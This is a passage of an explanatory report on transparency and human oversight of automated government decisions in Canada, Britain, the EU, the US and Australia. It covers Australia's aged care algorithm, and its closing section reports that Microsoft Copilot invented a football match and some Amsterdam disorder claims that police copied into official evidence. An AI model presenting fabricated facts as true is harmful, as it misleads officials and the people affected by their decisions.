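A system that scores 54% is at Level III, so a human must decide. The deduction for safeguards lowers the score to about 46%, which is Level II, and the system may then decide without a human. The department answers every question itself, so its own description of its safeguards can remove the requirement for a human decision.

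If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can take whatever measures it thinks appropriate under Canada's financial administration law. The directive itself does not cancel the department's decision or compensate the person affected.

The directive also leaves out systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. This exclusion is sensible, because checking someone's age doesn't need an impact assessment, but it can be hard to apply. The directive probably wouldn't cover the benefit formula in Anna's case, but it should cover the estimate of her two missing months, because that estimate rests on someone's judgement. A department that regarded the estimate as a calculation would leave it out in good faith.

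The directive also excludes the tax agency, the armed forces, national security systems, and any system from before April 2020 that has not been significantly modified.

Compliance is incomplete. The law professor Teresa Scassa noted in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments' assessments are supposed to be on the government's open data portal "and some are". World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found in 2024 that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. That department may automate more than others, or it may publish its assessments more reliably.

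### What a register entry reveals

Canada added an algorithm register in November 2025. It lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The federal government has over 200 departments and agencies, though some of those not listed may have no AI to report. According to the Government of Canada's page for the register, officials assembled the first version from existing material, including impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that no one had assessed or asked about could easily be missing.

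The register is also narrower than the directive, because it covers only AI and leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products. A rule-based system that decides applications could therefore need an impact assessment under the directive but not appear in the register.

One entry covers Electronic Social Insurance Number Automation, which uses computer vision to verify applicants' identity documents. Canadians need a social insurance number to work or to claim benefits. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, single out the entry's statement that the automation happens "when certain criteria are met". Applicants can't tell from this what the criteria are, or whether an officer will look at a document that fails them. Das and colleagues infer that officers must handle the difficult cases.

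The gap is partly due to how the disclosures are designed. The fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's name, description, main users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and developer, but none covers what a person does with the output. Across all 409 systems, the researchers found that departments rarely described how they trained staff to interpret results or recognise failures, and 24.4% of entries did not specify the data involved.

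They conclude that the register presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as part of a decision someone might contest. This is a fair reading of the entries, but they did not observe the offices where people use the systems, and staff may carefully check a system whose entry is uninformative. Many of the systems in the register were also unfinished, with 44% in development and 39% in production.

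Britain's template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, has a field for how staff use a tool and review its results, and another for appeals. Departments write the entries themselves. In response to such questions, the Department for Work and Pensions stated that humans make all payment decisions on benefit advances, but the same record mentions automatic approvals.

British departments were slow at first to publish algorithmic transparency records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later collected 136 from 73 public bodies.

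The government also met its target of publishing records for departments' tools by the end of 2025. But that target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded their associated public bodies. The total doesn't show how many tools went unidentified, and it reveals little about decisions that affect individuals. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), for example, describes records for a supercomputer that forecasts the weather and a risk rating that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit.

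The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which organisations and tools the publication requirement covers. Local councils are encouraged to publish but don't have to, so an English council in the same position as Anna's could publish nothing. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows bodies to withhold information that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people to game a system. The writer Morgan Hale points out in *The Compliance Cut* that the government does not say what happens to a body that fails to publish.

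In March 2026 officials evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. These measures don't test accuracy, so a clear but false record might do well on both.

The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, covers influential rule-based systems as well as AI and has a field for human intervention. *Global Index on Responsible AI* calls it an inventory of "all government algorithms", which describes its aim more accurately than its contents. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the register. Some of the rest were still experiments. The auditors could calculate this share because they asked the organisations directly instead of counting entries, so it is more informative than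 the British or Canadian totals.

A presidential order of December 2020 required American federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI, and Congress later put the requirement into law. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Two listed systems that turned out not to be AI. A year later the inventories covered more than 1,700 uses, and agencies classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

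The White House's 2025 guidance requires agencies to identify "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. An agency that describes the output as only one of several factors can avoid the label and the safeguards attached to it. The guidance also dropped an earlier requirement to notify people when AI had meaningfully influenced a decision against them.

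### The EU's right to know the machine's role

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows a person seriously harmed by a decision to demand a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, which include AI that public bodies use to assess benefit claims, evaluate students or examine asylum applications.

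Two further duties apply even if nobody asks for information. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must register that use in an EU database. It must also tell people if the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. As in Canada, the duty to inform people applies even if an official signs the decision.

All this was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public bodies have until August 2030 to make existing systems comply, unless they significantly change a system's design before then.

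Failing to inform people or to register can lead to a fine of up to €15 million. But each member state decides whether, and to what extent, regulators can fine its public bodies.

The public will not see some of the most sensitive uses, because police, migration, asylum and border authorities register their systems in a closed section of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Act also aims to exclude systems that only apply rules written by people, so a public body could automate an entire benefit decision with such software and owe no explanation under Article 86.

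Another gap is that the supplier of a system on the high-risk list can decide for itself that the system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This isn't allowed if the system profiles people. Even so, suppliers have a reason to describe the human's part as large and the system's as small.

### Where "solely automated" begins

The GDPR already required organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. An organisation could avoid these duties by pointing to a human later in the process. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

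SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts, and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument that only the lender had made a decision, she could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

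The ruling concerned contracts, but the same reasoning could apply when one public body sends risk scores to another. The ruling sets no numerical limit on reliance. A court might look at how often staff depart from the scores, but a low rate is ambiguous.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the check had used and how, in terms she could understand. It said a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest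 in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

That suggestion is useful because it requires an account of one person's case. Anna would learn far more from "if we had left out the two estimated months, you would owe nothing" than from a page of algebra. The law firm Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes that these rulings have influenced how regulators enforce the law. However, the right still covers only decisions made solely by automated means.

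Britain's more permissive scheme keeps that limit. The scheme comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the old rights with new Articles 22A to 22D, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. The Act puts the test of meaningful human involvement into statute, and anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can also declare by regulation that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful.

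If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person affected, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and have a human reconsider it if they ask.

The organisation itself applies the test first. If Anna's council sincerely regards Tom's forty seconds as meaningful involvement, it has no duty under these articles to tell her that a computer worked out her debt. She could challenge the classification if she knew how Tom had worked, but she does not receive the notice that might have prompted her to ask. Canada avoids this problem by requiring notice whether or not the human's part was meaningful.

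The UK Act is more lenient towards the police. They can withhold the safeguards if, for example, applying them would obstruct an investigation, provided that a human reconsiders the decision soon afterwards. Immigration officials have their own exemption from certain data rights. This exemption can prevent migrants from seeing the data that would show how a system treated them. The European Commission examined the exemption when reviewing whether British law still protects Europeans' data.

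### Australia's promised framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in July 2023 that the Australian government consider a single legal framework for automation in its services. The commission said that people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review. It also said that departments using automated decision-making should say so on their websites, explain in plain language how it works, and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It separately recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions.

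The last two proposals go further than most of the rules above. A register gives the owner's description of a system, but an expert who has the business rules, or an auditor who has access to the system, can compare that description with what the software does.

In November 2023 the government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the commission's recommendations. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) said the government had "committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework". But iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the commission had only asked the government to "consider" the framework and the auditing body. Accepting those recommendations therefore did not oblige it to create either.

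Officials consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated decision-making reform*. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). It had made much the same promise nearly three years earlier. No government bill appears to have followed by early December 2026. In 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had not followed two of the commission's recommendations when it automated aged care assessments.

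Several weaker rules apply in the meantime. An agency needs express authority from Parliament to let software make decisions under an Act, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal laws. The information regulator found such authority in 64 statutes. Anyone can look these up, but they do not show whether an agency uses the authority.

Freedom of information law also requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they use in making decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* details the regulator's search of 23 agencies' websites. Only four agencies disclosed in the required publications that they used automated decision-making, and they did not clearly explain how. None of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on it. Outside sources suggested that two more were likely using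 undisclosed automation.

An unusual sanction in this law bars an agency from disadvantaging someone by applying an unpublished rule or practice if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known about it. The regulator now treats the use of automated decision-making as information that agencies must publish, so a person in Anna's position could have an argument against the decision itself. She would still have to discover the unpublished practice and show what she would have done differently.

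Since February 2025 most federal agencies have also had to publish a statement about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes a study that found many agencies' statements hard to find or uninformative.

From 10 December 2026, a stronger duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that computer programs make alone and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. The duty applies if the decision could significantly affect someone and the program uses their personal information. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, it extends to rule-based software and even spreadsheets with automated formulas, so an agency can't avoid the duty by saying that its system isn't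 AI.

The distinction between deciding and contributing is valuable because it makes an agency commit publicly to one account or the other. But it describes kinds of decisions rather than individual ones. Anna could read that her council's software "contributes to" repayment demands and still not know whether Tom had checked hers. The new duty does not create a general right to human review, and agencies don't have to publish how their algorithms work.

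Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private bill on 7 September that is closer to what the Royal Commission wanted. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as a single standard for the whole federal government. The bill would require agencies to assess the risks before automating, notify the people affected, explain decisions to them, and ensure a human can override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman power to audit systems, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament in late November and is unlikely to pass without the support of the government, which has a majority in the House of Representatives.

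## Australia's aged care assessment algorithm, 2025 to 2026

Chaney's bill would guarantee that a person can override high-risk systems. The Australian government had removed such a power on 1 November 2025, when it launched Support at Home, which funds home care for older people. Software now works out the level of funding each applicant qualifies for. An assessor questions the applicant and an official called a delegate signs the decision, but neither may change the level of ongoing support the software produces. The government's public descriptions have overstated the power of both.

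### From the visit to the letter

An older person who applies for help at home may wait weeks for an assessment. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

An assessor called Dan visits Joan and enters her answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. Depending on her answers, he may also use one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, such as a mobility or memory test.

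The software then works in three layers, according to *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what Joan can do for herself. The second covers how far her needs are already met, for instance by her daughter cooking for her. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her care more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and support. The result is a funding class, such as SaH 3 or the more generous SaH 4. A separate algorithm sets her priority for receiving the funding.

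Suppose the software puts Joan in SaH 3, but Dan has watched her struggle to get out of a chair and thinks she needs SaH 4. His screen still has an override button, which prompts him for a reason when he presses it. But the department's instructions allow him to use it only to recommend something other than ongoing home support, such as end-of-life care, a short restorative programme or a nursing home place. If he recommends ongoing home support, he must accept SaH 3. The department planned to monitor the button and raise any unapproved use with the organisations that employ assessors, as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted.

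The delegate can't choose SaH 4 either, because the law requires her to apply the criteria in the government's rules. She signs the decision, and Joan receives a letter. If Dan made a mistake in the assessment, the delegate has 42 days to request a correction. Joan has 28 days to ask the department to review her class.

### What the minister and his officials said

In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". She told him that experienced clinicians could not override the algorithm (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae told Parliament that the algorithm does not replace assessors' input.

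Rae's statement is literally true, because the software cannot produce a result until Dan has questioned Joan, chosen the tests and recorded the answers, and his skill can affect her class. But Ryan was asking about the output, and the statement leaves out that Dan's opinion of the result has no effect on it. Ofqual's defence of the 2020 exam grades had the same weakness.

Officials had been franker in private. Before the launch, they prepared answers to questions that assessment organisations might ask, one of which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer did not dispute this, but said that assessors would use their clinical judgement to complete the questionnaire and that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. Whoever wrote the question understood the objection that Ryan would raise three months later,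 although a draft question is not a statement of policy.

The script for these calls also presented the new restriction as a clarification. Officials were to say that the department had "clarified" when assessors could override the algorithm, and then that the circumstances were "now limited" to the exceptions. The second description is more accurate, because assessors were losing the power to override the algorithm in other cases.

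The papers also include a note of 14 October 2025 from Rachel Blackwood, who ran the assessments branch. She wrote that delegates "decide on the classification levels", which is legally true under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, and added in the next sentence that they must follow the rules. Her colleagues would have understood the limit. The delegate is more like the licensing clerk in *Strange Loops*, who can't make exceptions, but someone who heard only that delegates decide would picture a person weighing up Joan's needs. British law does not apply here, but the delegate's signature would also fail the ICO's draft test of meaningful involvement, because she has no authority to change the classification.

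### A restriction that the rules do not mention

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessors that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 allowed only the class the software assigned. Paul Scarr, a Liberal senator, looked up the section and found no reference to overriding assessments. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) added that the rules had gone before a parliamentary scrutiny committee on which he sat, and that there had been no suggestion of guidelines to prevent overrides.

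The department's reading of the law is still probably right. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later accepted that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. A rule that fixes the criteria for every class can remove discretion implicitly, so legislators can easily miss the effect. Scarr's account doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead the committee. But the omission was material, because members who knew about the restriction could have asked who would correct a wrong result.

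Officials were still working through the consequences shortly before the launch. On 19 October one wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of the exchange before releasing it, so the exact issue is unclear.

The same official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. But the official also acknowledged in the email that the rules set out only the first two layers and omit the regression equations in the third. A regression equation gives each factor a numerical weight, which analysts usually estimate from data. Without the weights, neither Joan nor an expert could work out her class from the rules. The department nevertheless told assessors in its script that section 81-10 defined the criteria for each class.

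The audit office's description of the algorithm as "rules-based" also needs qualifying because of these equations. The software applies fixed instructions, but its weights were probably derived from the trial data rather than set directly as policy. If so, anyone challenging the weights would need to examine the data as well as the rules.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" in the absence of more transparency. This does not really conflict with the official's email, because department staff could inspect equations that the public could not. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's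 result.

### What 22,000 assessments could show

The figure of 22,000 comes from a three-month trial that the department began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The department wanted these mainly as data for refining its classification system, and it then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough.

Taylor Fry examined the data but not the model the department was building from them. Its opinion took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision, which it described as an important limitation. The consultants wrote that it was "out of scope" to examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding, and urged the department not to rely solely on their opinion.

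The data also had gaps. Fewer than 3% of participants took the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. More worryingly, very few took the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important these were. The model's designers therefore had less evidence about people with dementia than the total of 22,002 suggests, although the second half of the trial may have supplied enough.

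Responding to the Ombudsman, the department cited the trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to improve the algorithm. This partly meets Taylor Fry's recommendation for a period of testing. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

Evidence at a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials, appears to contradict the department. The Aged Care Guide reports that the algorithm "was never trialled before rollout", and that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override. The most likely explanation is that the department had trialled the questions but not the finished algorithm in its new role. An official who cites 22,000 assessments is then telling the truth about the trial of the questions, but a listener will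 probably take the figure as evidence that the algorithm was trialled too.

If assessors were overriding the tool's results in the year before the launch, the department could have gathered better evidence by examining a sample of those cases to see whether the assessor or the tool was right. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. A mistake does carry through if one result determines which rule the software applies next, but errors can partly cancel out if the software adds several results together. An assessor may also use only one of the 11 tests. The article also objects that there are no studies of how well integrated assessments predict the services people receive or how they fare, and this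 objection is harder to answer.

### Complaints and reviews

By April 2026, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Crossbenchers had already written to Rae in February to ask for an urgent update. Their letter, *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026), listed the assessment system among their constituents' problems.

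Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results by the middle of the year. The group's members earn more when their clients have more funding, so it has an interest in finding people whose needs the tool has underrated. The examples are still useful because a clinician could check each one.

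The results of formal reviews give a better idea of what happens when someone looks again.

| Outcome of the review request | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Of the 224 decisions that reviewers either upheld or changed, they changed 59%. That is a high rate, but it can't be applied to everyone the tool has assessed, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review. The totals also don't show whether reviewers were correcting an assessor's answers or disagreeing with the class that followed from them. The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret because some people may have got what they wanted in another way, and others may have given up.

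The government's opponents compared the algorithm to Robodebt, and so did Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel. He made the comparison because clinical assessors can't override the algorithm even when they disagree with it. An important difference is that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, whereas here the law itself appears to prevent assessors from correcting the result.

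### What the Ombudsman and the Senate committee concluded

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April. HelloCare reported criticism that the investigation would cover complaints about the tool but not the algorithm. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) was more positive, and stressed the need for human oversight, transparency and review.

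In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how assessors' answers produced the result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them.

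Critics were partly right to be concerned about the investigation's scope. As EconoTimes notes, the investigation did not settle whether the algorithm judges people's clinical needs correctly, and it produced no error rate. The report is strong evidence that Joan had no adequate way to understand or correct her class, but it doesn't establish whether SaH 3 was wrong.

A Senate committee reached a similar view about overrides. In November 2026 it recommended that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The Senate had asked the committee to examine Support at Home on 4 November 2025, three days after the program's launch. The terms of reference, in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support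 at Home Program*, list subjects including prices, co-payments, financial hardship and pressure on hospitals. They do not list the assessment tool, but they allow the committee to consider "any other related matters".

### The case for a fixed result

The government's main argument is consistency. Funding is limited, and the department wants people with similar needs to receive the same amount wherever they live and whoever assesses them. If one assessor moves a woman up to Support at Home classification 4 because he likes her, while a stricter assessor leaves her equally frail neighbour in classification 3, the neighbour loses out for no good reason. The government also argues that the earlier system misallocated care. A royal commission on aged care recommended in 2021 that a single assessment process replace the separate programmes then in use.

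This is a serious argument, and people who want overrides back sometimes overlook it. An assessor's discretion can help a confident applicant more than a quiet one. But a tool can be consistent and still wrong. If it underrates the needs of everyone with motor neurone disease, as The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) suggests it does, all of them will receive the same inadequate support. A single assessment process can also allow overrides.

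To show that the new system allocates care better, the department would need experts to reassess a sample of people from before and after the change without knowing the original results. No such comparison appears to be public.

The department could also have controlled inconsistency without banning overrides. Its software already prompts assessors for a reason, and its staff monitor how assessors use the button. Staff could have looked for assessors who raised classes unusually often, or had a second clinician check a sample of the changes.

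### Who could change a result in future

In June 2026 Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to override the algorithm (HelloCare, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule the algorithm*, 2026). That month the government was planning a "rapid review" of how the system sets priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review would not cover human oversight.

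The Senate passed the bill on 2 July with the support of the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, who co-sponsored it. The governing Labor Party voted against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae instead promised a government mechanism for human oversight of contested decisions, to be worked out over the winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee such oversight.

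| Proposal | When a person could intervene | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Override bill | A qualified assessor believes the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority | Passed by the Senate, stalled in the House of Representatives |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | A delegate finds the result clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | "Noted" by the department, which prefers a narrower process for complex cases |
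| Government's review route | Exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |

The bill is unlikely to pass the House, where Labor has a majority and moved to shut down debate on it, as Aged Care Insite reported. The government's route may help people with unusual conditions, but it is less likely to help Joan if her problem is a common one, such as a weight in the third layer that is slightly too low for everyone with Parkinson's disease.

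The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets classes and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the tool's results with clinical judgement, they could establish its error rate, which the Ombudsman did not do.

According to HelloCare (2026), Ruston's bill would also give people assessed since November 2025 the right to seek a reassessment and require their notices to explain how the tool was used. Joan could then learn from her letter that software had set her class, and that neither Dan nor the delegate had been free to choose another.

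## Undisclosed generative AI in official evidence and reports

The department responsible for Australia's aged care algorithm knew what its software did, although older people did not. With generative AI, by contrast, one employee can copy a chatbot's false answer into official work, and nobody else in the organisation may know where it came from. This happened at West Midlands Police in 2025, and the chief constable then gave Parliament two wrong explanations.

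### A football match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council convened a safety advisory group, in which council officials, police and others advise on the conditions for an event. The police expected protests and had intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves, but at first intended to let the visiting fans attend.

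On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Copilot gave a match against West Ham that had never happened. Guildford (2026), then chief constable, described in a letter to MPs how the error spread. The manager emailed the result the same day to the silver commander, the officer in tactical charge, who noted it in the operational plan. The manager also presented it to a meeting of senior officers on 17 September. A document for the advisory group, dated 23 October, then included the match and gave its date as 9 November 2023.

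Also on 17 September, an independent ethics panel asked the force how it would handle access to Copilot. An assistant chief constable replied that the force had already written a policy on who could use it and for what, according to minutes quoted by The JC, a Jewish newspaper. The force was still working out what training to offer.

The advisory group decided on 16 October that no Maccabi fans should attend. Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the oral briefings before that decision did not mention the West Ham match, so it can't have persuaded the group. But the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and this time the evidence it was given included the false match.

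### The claims about Amsterdam

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), by a cross-party group of MPs, cites confidential evidence that some key claims about disorder in Amsterdam came from Copilot, as the West Ham match had. Maccabi had played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, and the police's view of that match was the "tipping point" that led them to recommend a ban. This evidence weakens Guildford's claim to MPs that the West Ham error had no material impact, which would have been fair if Copilot had contributed nothing else.

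Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the October document, including these four.

| Claim by the police | What inspectors found | Source the police gave |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi's latest UK match was against West Ham | There was no such match | Social media, then Google, finally Copilot |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police said they deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris | The silver commander's estimate |
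| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group | The Dutch police |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities | The Dutch police |

The committee says that a letter the police sent to the advisory group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision, drew partly on an AI search. The letter included the claim about the river. The committee does not give a full list of the claims that came from Copilot.

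Nobody can now fully separate what Copilot made up from what officers misheard or exaggerated. A chief inspector spoke to Dutch commanders by video on 1 October, but nobody recorded the meeting. He typed up his handwritten notes in an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. When the Dutch police disputed the force's account, Guildford defended the chief inspector's integrity and suggested that the Dutch had come under pressure. Neither Guildford nor the MPs questioning him knew that some of the disputed claims might not have come from the Dutch.

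### Three explanations in six weeks

On 1 December 2025 Guildford told the committee that the West Ham error resulted from "social media scraping". Paul Kohler, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether the police had done an AI search and put the result into the document. Guildford replied, "No, not at all", according to UK Parliament's transcript.

Kohler asked again on 6 January 2026. This time Guildford blamed a Google search, which he said an officer had tried after finding nothing in the national football intelligence system. He also said, "We do not use AI". When the chair asked whether he meant Google's own AI function, he said he had been told it was just a Google search. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable beside him, added that "AI was not used", as the session's transcript records.

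On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot. He apologised and said he had honestly believed the Google explanation, which others had given him. In a later letter he said he had learned of Copilot's role on 9 January, when the force was answering the inspectorate's questions. He had told the inspectors, too, that the force had not used AI to prepare the document, but another interviewee told them clearly that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a falsehood that generative AI presents as fact.

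The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But the committee understood that staff had by then told others in the force about the use of AI, so someone should have briefed him and O'Hara correctly. Guildford also had five weeks to look into the matter after Kohler first asked about AI. The committee accused him of "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

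That verdict seems fair. The Google explanation was partly true, since Guildford wrote in his second letter that the force's football officer had also run a Google search. Whoever briefed Guildford may have known only about that search. The broader statement that the force did not use AI is harder to excuse, because less than four months earlier one of its assistant chief constables had told the ethics panel about the Copilot policy.

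The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he announced his retirement days later. Some coverage then overstated the use of AI. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* reported that Guildford himself had used AI to compile the intelligence, but the inspectorate had not found that he did.

The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced on 26 August 2026 that it was investigating three people for possible gross misconduct (Guildford, another senior officer and a member of staff) and two more officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the member of staff took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegation it describes against Guildford is about his oversight of the document, not what he told MPs. The watchdog had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and there appears to have been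 no outcome by early December.

### A tool that nobody has to buy

The Post Office had a contract for Horizon, and Fujitsu kept an archive of the system's known errors. Robodebt went through Cabinet. In both cases, investigators could look for a document showing what the system was for and who had approved it.

Copilot leaves far fewer records. According to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), police forces in England and Wales get it through a national agreement for Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word and Outlook. Because a force doesn't need to buy it separately, there may be no procurement file or supplier's description of a particular use. If an employee uses a free chatbot on their own phone, the employer has no record of it.

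A general tool also has no fixed purpose. The intelligence manager could have used Copilot both to tidy up an email and to research a football club's history. A public register of systems might accurately list Copilot as an aid to office work, but that entry would not help an MP asking about West Ham.

The claim also looked more reliable each time someone passed it on. A chatbot's answer became an email from an intelligence specialist, then part of an operational plan, then a briefing to senior officers, and finally police information for a public body. Guildford's letter does not say whether the first email mentioned Copilot. If it didn't, later readers could have repeated the claim in good faith. The force's intelligence structure was supposed to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the material in the October document had bypassed it.

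In January the acting chief constable, Scott Green, suspended Copilot across the force "until further notice", The JC reported. The suspension was still in place in early March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). The suspension may reduce careless use, but it can't stop people using other chatbots. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the original use of Copilot had been unauthorised, so someone had already broken the force's rules.

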